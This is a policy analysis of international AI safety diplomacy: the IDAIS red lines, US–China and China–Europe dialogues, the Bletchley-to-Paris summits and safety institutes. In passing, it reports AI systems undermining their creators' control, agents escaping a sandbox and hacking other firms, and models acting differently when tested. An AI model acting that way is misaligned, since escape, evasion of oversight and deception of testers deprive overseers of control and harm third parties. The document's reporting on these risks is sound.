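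For enforcement, the scientists proposed that each country register large models and training runs and adopt rules that match a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. The United States and China would each have to let outsiders judge their laws and accept trade penalties if those laws fell short.

The list does not cover military uses of AI. A state could respect all five lines and still deploy autonomous weapons or use AI in its nuclear warning systems. This omission probably made agreement easier.

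### Venice, Shanghai and London

The Venice meeting dealt with how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Its 33 signatories included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, a serving official from Singapore, so the series is not purely track two.

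They made three proposals. National safety authorities should meet in an international body and agree on incident reports, emergency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger action). Developers of the most capable models should have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Because AI is difficult to check from outside, governments and philanthropists should pay for research into ways to verify such claims, eventually including mechanisms built into AI chips. The earlier demand for a third of research budgets had by then become a call for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending.

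Earlier statements had described loss of control mostly as a future danger. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun.

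The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. All four founders signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories predicted that criminals, terrorists and lone individuals would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They say in the text published by Tsinghua AIR (2026) that preparation has lagged so badly that some damage is now likely, and that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

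The requests are more practical than before. The signatories want governments to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities themselves, and to agree with developers on thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release. They want a legal compact to back those thresholds because they consider voluntary promises insufficient. They also ask developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them, and want companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen orders. For open-weight models, they recommend removing dangerous biological material from the training data, one of the few precautions that can still work after a developer releases the weights. This recommendation matters most in China, where, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in September 2026, companies release their best models with open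 weights.

The fourth red line on the scientists' 2024 Beijing list was that no AI system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London statement said that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and could execute operations that used to take specialists weeks. In September, Kimmel cited AI agents that had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and hacked other companies. Models had thus reached the red line or come very close to it. The London statement does not mention red lines, and its discussion of cyberattacks is mainly about who should have access to the ability, and when.

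### Whether anyone adopted the red lines

There is no evidence that any government or company has adopted the Beijing list as written. On the second day in Beijing, the organisers presented it to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI, then the parent organisation of the Safe AI Forum, does not name the officials.

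After Venice, Zhang Ya-Qin went further, saying in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang is one of the founders and gives no example. The phrase "red lines" was also in official use before the Beijing meeting. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records that China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at Davos in January 2024 of lines that AI must not cross. The Ditchley statement could have influenced Li's speech, but the Beijing statement came after it.

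The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, came closest to adopting the IDAIS recommendations. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers, with red lines and early-warning indicators. The framework overlaps with most of the Beijing list, covering cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI. It adds manipulation of people and collusion between systems. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models against the framework's thresholds. IDAIS probably influenced the framework directly, since two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which recommends early-warning thresholds, and the laboratory helped host IDAIS, also in July 2025. The Venice signatories wrote that they were themselves building on companies' existing safety policies, which already contained such thresholds.

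Companies have preferred to set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them promised to identify dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model reached them. Many Western firms signed, but only one Chinese frontier company did at the time, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* later found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the promise. More recent signs are mixed but better. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had been released in stages and that the makers of another, Kimi, were restricting its use for cyberattacks. Both steps resemble the London requests, but a company might take them anyway once its model became good at hacking.

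Xi Jinping named loss of control over AI as a risk in a public speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that Xi meant what the scientists mean by the term. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggests a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power, and which even an obedient AI system could threaten.

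### China and Europe

Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* reports that CISS began exchanges with think tanks in Europe and Southeast Asia after starting its talks with Brookings. In 2024 and 2025, it held four meetings with European experts to discuss how AI affects international security. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva that has worked in China since 2008, co-hosted the meetings. Participants came from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies.

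Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (April 2026) reports firm agreement that the risks are urgent and that the talks should continue. The participants also drew up a common list of risks. An enemy can corrupt the data a military system learns from. Officers may trust a machine's advice too readily, or have too little time to question it. Faked video could inflame a crisis, and AI might make governments more willing to use force.

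The experts applied these concerns to two scenarios. In the first, at sea, software that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian vessel. The experts blamed poor training data and the lack of a standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after such an error. In the second, on land, an AI-enabled weapon acts in a way nobody intended, which raises the question of whether responsibility lies with the algorithm, the operators or the people who were supposed to oversee them.

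The most specific recommendation is to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people have time to think. Armed forces buy these systems largely for their speed, so a commander who slowed down would give up part of that advantage and have to trust the enemy to do the same. The experts favoured a step-by-step approach to confidence-building measures, starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability and adding exchanges of information about incidents. They did not propose a particular hotline, notification or inspection.

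The summary is least informative about disagreement. It says that Chinese and European experts had different priorities and perspectives on "certain issues" but does not name those issues. It lists three difficulties that both sides face: opaque systems, the speed of decisions, and private companies whose control of the technology weakens the state's control. Most specialists in any country would accept this list. The glossaries from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks are more useful for understanding disagreement.

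British participation is possible but unconfirmed, because the summary names no participants and does not mention the United Kingdom. It also does not mention nuclear weapons, although two European states have them.

The organisers recommend inviting defence and foreign-policy officials to future meetings as observers. The Brookings talks already had official observers, and both think tanks sent summary reports to government departments, according to Xiao and Zhu. CISS can also reach the Chinese government through its commissioned research for several ministries, including the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The summary does not show that the European side has a comparable route, and Europe has no single government for it to reach.

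### Thailand, May 2024

The US–China meeting in Thailand was part of a series that began to cover AI in about 2018. Two American participants described it in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who did not want to be named. Neither identified the organisers.

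The former official said that the Chinese side liked to begin with broad principles. To show that principles were not enough, the group acted out an accident between two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which one country's weapon killed the other's pilot. A fault in the algorithm caused the accident, but the players realised that nobody would believe this in a tense moment. A government can make such an explanation credible only if it has worked on testing and openness beforehand.

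By about 2020 the two sides were writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalled that they "were talking past each other" until both put their definitions on paper. They then moved to standards for testing, including what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its equipment, so the group tried to set out what a proper investigation involves. The aim was for a rival to trust the owner to find the cause and fix it before returning the weapon to service. This is one of the few proposals in any of these dialogues that assumes there will be no inspections, though it still requires one side to believe the other's report.

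When the talks turned to acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the harm would be "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

The American team hoped to finish the testing standards in Thailand and start on a new subject, the use of generative AI to design chemical and biological weapons. DefenseScoop did not report whether the standards were completed. The Americans had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards. One participant claimed that without track two talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials on both sides had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from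 an interested party, and ChatGPT alone may have been enough to put AI on the agenda.

The former official assumed that every meeting included someone collecting intelligence, and did not mind, because the American message would reach Beijing faster through Chinese intelligence.

### How many dialogues there are, and who attends

In September 2026 Kimmel reported that Concordia AI had counted 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West, but did not give the date of the count or its criteria. The figure may come from Concordia AI's annual report, published that July. In a clearer count from May 2024, Concordia AI found eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI and were either track two or track one-and-a-half. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models. The total grew by half in about two years if both counts used the same criteria, which is uncertain.

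Either number overstates how many people are involved, because the same people and organisations take part in more than one dialogue. Fu Ying has taken part in both the Brookings talks and IDAIS. CISS runs the Brookings and European series, and in July 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and others, which means that Concordia AI takes part in the activity it counts.

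The overlap is relevant to Xu and Sun's complaint that foreign-policy and military people crowd out scientists and companies. Sun belongs to CISS, and the complaint fits the Thailand group and the early Brookings rounds well, but not IDAIS, which had already met twice when they wrote in June 2024. Xu and Sun hoped that scientists would take the politics out of the talks and work on practical problems such as biased algorithms and faked video, instead of raising alarm about existential risks. The scientists at IDAIS instead made existential risk their main subject and proposed new laws, audits and trade penalties.

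IDAIS has done less to bring in companies. None of the signatories at Ditchley Park worked for a leading AI developer. In Beijing, the founder of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of RealAI signed, but nobody from an American developer did. In Venice, the signatories included one researcher from Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed at any of these three meetings. Although individual employees can explain how models work, they cannot promise that their companies will delay a release.

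Industry experts also take part in other dialogues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from an eighth round of talks that included them, but these talks cover the digital economy as a whole. A scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026 was closer to an AI dialogue with industry participation. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists its steering committee, which included Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, as well as Chris Meserole, a founder of the Brookings dialogue who now works for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

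The larger gap is between scientists and former military and government officials. The scientists at IDAIS understand the models but do not discuss their military use, while the former generals and officials in the Thailand series discuss military use with fewer people who build the systems. In Kimmel's small poll, participants from AI safety work and unofficial talks thought official progress was more likely on nearly every topic than former negotiators did. This difference suggests that the groups need each other, because the negotiators have seen more talks fail and the scientists may better understand how little time there is.

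There is no sign that Russians took part in any of the three dialogues. No Russian institution appears among the IDAIS signatories at Ditchley Park, Beijing or Venice, and the accounts of the later meetings mention no Russians. The China–Europe summary refers only to Chinese and European experts. DefenseScoop describes the Thailand talks as American and Chinese, with one reference to "international experts". Russia has no frontier model, so the scientists have little reason to approach its laboratories, and the war in Ukraine has made it awkward for Western hosts to invite its experts. Russian specialists do attend roundtables on AI in nuclear command, because their country's arsenal makes them hard to leave out.

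## Britain's Bletchley Park summit and the meetings that followed

The British government also invited China but not Russia to the first summit of governments on AI safety. The summit took place on 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads and academics. The United States and China both signed the resulting declaration, in which they accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm.

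### Why China came and Russia did not

Shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chinese models can cause harm in Britain regardless of its relations with Beijing, and safety rules that only Western companies follow would not prevent this. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), many participants agreed that governments had to look beyond their traditional groupings and work with countries that have different interests.

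The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security. Members of Parliament were already worried about Chinese espionage. That September, newspapers had reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.

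Sunak kept the invitation but limited what it covered. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, when the countries agreed the declaration. China was absent on the second day, when a smaller group of governments, mostly American allies, met the heads of AI companies. They agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Such testing lets officials examine unreleased products, and the companies whose safety policies the summit discussed, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were all American or American-owned. Excluding China from that meeting answered part of Truss's complaint. It also left China out of the summit's main practical measure against the danger it had helped describe.

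The list of countries represented includes Ukraine, which Britain was arming, but not Russia. The war and Russia's lack of a frontier model probably explain its absence, as well as the absence of Russians from the scientists' dialogues. Russia's absence would have mattered more at a meeting about weapons, but military uses of AI were not the main subject on either day.

### What the signatories promised

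Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its makers did not want. By agreeing to the declaration, China's government acknowledged a version of the loss-of-control problem almost three years before Xi Jinping raised it in public.

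The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies according to the risks, and they accepted that these policies "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They agreed to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024, the only date in the text. They also encouraged developers to be open, where appropriate to the context, about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

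No government had to change a law, report an accident or let anyone inspect a model. The text sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it does not mention autonomous weapons, nuclear command or export controls. The scientists who had met at Ditchley Park called for registration and independent audits a day before the summit opened, but the governments adopted neither.

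Participants discussed several stronger ideas but left them for later summits. The chair's summary lists a suggestion that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Other participants wanted governments to test models during training or to limit how often a system may fail.

The declaration was vague enough for both China and the United States to sign. Several passages also suited Beijing, including repeated references to existing international forums and a promise to help developing countries build up their own AI. Neither China nor the United States gave up anything by signing. The declaration was valuable mainly because it got both governments to agree that frontier models were a subject for diplomacy, before they had held official talks on AI with each other.

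### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom signed a leaders' declaration and a longer ministers' statement. China took no part in the leaders' session, which was held by video. It sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, in which ministers went further than at Bletchley by promising to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. China may have objected to that promise, or to signing a text that a smaller group had largely prepared. The summit's main product was a set of promises by companies, including one Chinese frontier developer.

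In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, which gave much more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. Computer Weekly contrasted it with Bletchley and Seoul, which had concentrated on risk and on scientific cooperation to reduce it. In Paris, politicians and executives complained about red tape and announced hundreds of billions in infrastructure spending. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that sixty-one signatories, including China, backed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

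The United States objected to regulation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. He argued that too many rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* interpreted this as an appeal to other countries not to work with China. A government with that view had little interest in a joint statement with Beijing, whatever its wording.

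Britain objected that the statement did too little. A government spokesman, quoted in City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, said that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on opportunity and security.

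The two governments refused the same statement for different reasons. Britain's stated reason may not have been the real one. Britain had written the Bletchley text, which is hardly clearer about global governance than the Paris statement, and a new administration in Washington was watching which countries sided with it. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal as part of a turn away from safety and towards American priorities. But the Bletchley text covered cyberattacks and biotechnology at some length, and a government that cared about those subjects could reasonably find the Paris statement thin. Both considerations probably mattered. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal put at risk the credibility Britain had earned as a champion of AI safety.

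India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration was the first since Bletchley that the United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed. By then the subject had shifted to access and economic development, where governments give up even less by signing.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to agree a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United Kingdom signed it, although some early reports leave it out. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that evening, lists six countries, without Britain, with a note that the list was still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published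 the next day, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the discussion and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also took part, but that the United States did not sign. China did not sign either, and Russia is not on the list of signatories. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. No Chinese developer signed.

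| Meeting | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed; left out of the second-day agreement on testing | Host; signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended the ministers' meeting; did not sign | Co-host; signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Attended; did not sign | Signed | Attended; did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
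| Paris Call, November 2026 | Took part; did not sign | Did not sign | Took part; signed |

Russia signed none of the texts from Bletchley, Seoul or the two Paris meetings.

The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, especially about companies. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to keep a way of shutting down models under their control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents, including any in which an AI system escapes control. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download.

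Many of these commitments are qualified. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reports between governments and companies, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and it does set no common limit on risk. The wording also differed slightly between versions issued on the day. The Canadian version gives the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French presidency's version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification. The addition is welcome, but the text does not specify who would verify what.

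The Paris Call's missing signatures limit it more than its soft wording does. A warning system for AI incidents is most useful between countries that might suspect each other of causing them, but most of the governments that signed the Call are already on friendly terms.

### A report that nobody has to agree with

The longest-lasting product of the Bletchley summit is probably the International AI Safety Report. Every country present, including China, welcomed a British plan to survey what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the scientists' dialogues, to lead the writing. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

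Academics write the report, and an advisory panel of government nominees comments on it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, count more than 100 experts involved and more than thirty governments represented on the panel. Unlike governments reviewing the summaries of the UN's climate science panel, the nominees do not have to approve the text line by line. Bengio's writers control the content and describe evidence without recommending policies. A Chinese nominee can therefore help correct a passage on cyberattacks without committing Beijing to act on them, and an American nominee who opposes all regulation can do the same.

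China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the 2025 edition, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the scientists' dialogues, served as senior advisers. Russia had no nominee because the panel grew out of the list of countries at Bletchley, and Russia had been left out of that summit. As a result, the Russian government has no expert inside the process who could vouch for the report in Moscow.

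Because the report relies largely on published research, governments learn little from it about each other's secret or military work, where mutual suspicion is greatest. It is also hard to find a decision in Beijing or Washington that the report caused. But it does give governments a common reference. If Chinese and American officials argue about whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, for example, both can start from a description of the evidence that experts nominated by each side have seen and criticised.

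### From safety institute to security institute

Britain announced the world's first AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States set up its own soon afterwards. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that the institutes would work together, and later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This cooperation put into practice the discussions of the summit's second day, which China did not attend.

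In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At Bletchley the government had described an institute that would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. After the renaming, ministers wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

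The British body's new name has mixed effects on relations with China. The subjects it still covers, such as the use of AI to help make biological weapons, are the ones on which Chinese and Western experts agree most easily. But Chinese officials will find it harder to approach a body that presents itself as part of national security, and its own staff will have stricter rules about whom they may meet.

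The institute has kept its standing with American companies. Cavanaugh and Singer write that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, so that it could look for weaknesses before the models reached critical infrastructure. Anthropic, an American company, granted that access and could withdraw it.

The national institutes formed an international network in 2024, and according to Opinio Juris, the British institute has led or jointly led many of its activities. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member and had no single equivalent body at the time. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety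 and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. The international network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again without the word "safety".

There is a good reason to keep the network's membership narrow. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, an examiner needs to know which questions a weapon-maker would ask and what a correct answer looks like. Few governments would share that knowledge with a rival. Much other knowledge about testing is less sensitive, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Chinese developers release powerful models that people everywhere can download, so Western countries benefit if those developers test them well. The Paris Call offers a partial solution, since its signatories want to publish their non-sensitive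 findings in a standard format in a public repository. Chinese laboratories could use the repository without joining the network.

### What Britain and China discuss

British and Chinese officials also talk about AI directly. Before David Lammy, then foreign secretary, went to Beijing in October 2024, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between the two countries. The following February Prime Minister Keir Starmer named AI as a field for more collaboration when Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, visited London, according to CBBC's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*. (CBBC is the China-Britain Business Council, a trade body.)

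China and the UK held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the chairs were Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, head of the British Foreign Office's department for international science and technology. The choice of chairs suggests that the two sides may have had different ideas of what kind of subject AI is. Officials from China's internet regulator and its industry and science ministries also attended, as did officials from the British technology and trade departments and the Cabinet Office.

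According to the Chinese account, Chinese and British officials discussed policy and the opportunities and challenges of AI. They agreed to stay in touch about global governance, carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation) and help developing countries. The account mentions safe development in general terms, but not frontier models, testing or military use. The topics it includes are mostly China's usual priorities, and British officials may have raised others that it leaves out.

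In January 2026, after a run of hacking accusations, British and Chinese security officials set up a separate forum on hacking called the Cyber Dialogue, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). It lets them discuss deterrence in private and is meant to stop incidents from escalating. AI is not its stated subject, but as more hackers use AI, officials in the Cyber Dialogue may well have more to say about AI security than those in the AI dialogue.

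Starmer visited Beijing the same month. According to CBBC (2026), Premier Li Qiang spoke of cooperation on AI alongside energy, manufacturing and shipping, a grouping that suggests he had business in mind. The two foreign ministers met in Beijing in June. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) reports that Yvette Cooper again listed AI as a field for cooperation, along with energy and climate change. Wang asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way", in other words to restrict Chinese companies less. Burnham became prime minister in July. The summary of his first reported call with Xi, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026), mentioned domestic security, Ukraine and Hong Kong but not AI.

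### Britain as a bridge

British governments' claim that their country can bring the AI powers together was fair in November 2023. The United States and China had no official talks on AI at the time, and Britain got both to sign a declaration on the technology's dangers. The claim has weakened since, because the United States and China opened their own talks six months later and do not need Britain as an intermediary. At the Paris summit in 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration that China and France signed.

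The objections within Britain also remain. Dawn's *UK's PM Starmer tells Xi he wants 'sophisticated' ties with China* (2026), published during the visit, noted that British security services say China routinely spies on the government, which China denies. Nothing in the record of the summits suggests that Britain lost any secrets by inviting China. The first day at Bletchley produced only general statements, and China was not in the room when testing was discussed. Truss's warning is a stronger argument against technical cooperation, where British officials would have information worth stealing.

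Britain offers Canada closer cooperation than it offers China. In October 2026 it renewed a partnership under which the British and Canadian institutes share information about frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Britain only exchanges views with China. If it gave Chinese officials anything like the Canadian arrangement, American companies might lose trust in its institute and stop showing it their unreleased models. The institute would then have much less to tell anyone, and Beijing would have less reason to talk to Britain.

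Britain can still play a smaller role by hosting meetings, paying for a scientific report that Chinese experts help to review, and publishing methods that anyone can use. Its next large opportunity is its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, where Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and to work on international standards. The United States, China and Russia are all members, so Britain will not be deciding which of them to invite.

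## The first official US–China talks in 2024

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint text. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

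### An agreement to talk

The two governments announced the talks in different terms. According to the American account, archived by the American Presidency Project, the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave no purpose. The Carnegie Endowment called the agreement modest and noted that the form and scope of the talks were unclear. It also found the Chinese government's statement vaguer than the American one because the Chinese statement listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

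Another five months passed before Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed on a first meeting. Beforehand, an American official said in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems and no planned results. American officials would not comment on a possible pledge about nuclear weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in Reuters's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that the officials also stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation. Those policies included the limits on chip sales, China's main grievance, so the Americans had ruled out bargaining over them before the delegations met.

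### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Two Americans and one Chinese official chaired the meeting. Tarun Chhabra led work on technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Americans also brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. The Chinese delegation was broader, with people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

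The next day each side published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". According to the statement, the Americans explained their approach to AI safety, argued that AI must be safe and trustworthy before anyone can enjoy its benefits, and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The statement gave no examples of misuse. A former international lawyer who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs thought the concerns were probably about surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that the Biden administration needed to be seen raising them in an election year.

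The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, also described the tone politely. It said that China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, and that its delegates had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and pressure". The only points of agreement it records are that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that both reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed near San Francisco.

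According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegates tried to get the technology limits reversed and proposed joint research projects. American officials were unlikely to accept either, since joint research could pass on the knowledge that the export controls were meant to keep from China. China's interest in the UN was partly defensive, because a UN process would make it harder for the American government or American companies to set the rules. Such a process also appealed to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. In their statement, the Americans spoke of building "global consensus" but avoided saying where.

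### Why there was no second meeting

At first both governments seemed willing to continue. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in June that Washington wanted more talks and suggested comparing how the two sides align frontier models with human values. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in the state-run China Daily, presented the Geneva meeting as a new platform where each country could learn from the other's rules. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still expected a second round, which had not taken place when the Biden administration left office.

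Ryan Hass of Brookings, who had helped run Xi's last state visit to Washington, blamed poor preparation for what he called a "shambolic" meeting. He said in the Brookings podcast that officials should agree on the agenda and expected results before they meet. Hass was outside government in 2024, and he helps run an unofficial dialogue that could do some of that preparation, so he was partly arguing for his own work.

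Chinese scholars made the same complaint, however. Two days after the Lima meeting, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, listed three practical problems with the official talks: expectations differed; government officials, unlike engineers, turn technical questions into political ones; and arguments about sanctions took up time that should have gone to urgent common risks. They proposed preparatory meetings, or unofficial ones authorised by the governments, and wanted the next round to work through case studies instead of general positions. Sun takes part in the same dialogue as Hass, so he had the same interest.

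Sun and Zhang put more of the blame on American policy. In their view, Washington wanted to keep AI safety separate from its technology restrictions, but no government would talk freely with another that was trying to hold it back. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, was harsher, citing observers who blamed an American "obsession" with competition.

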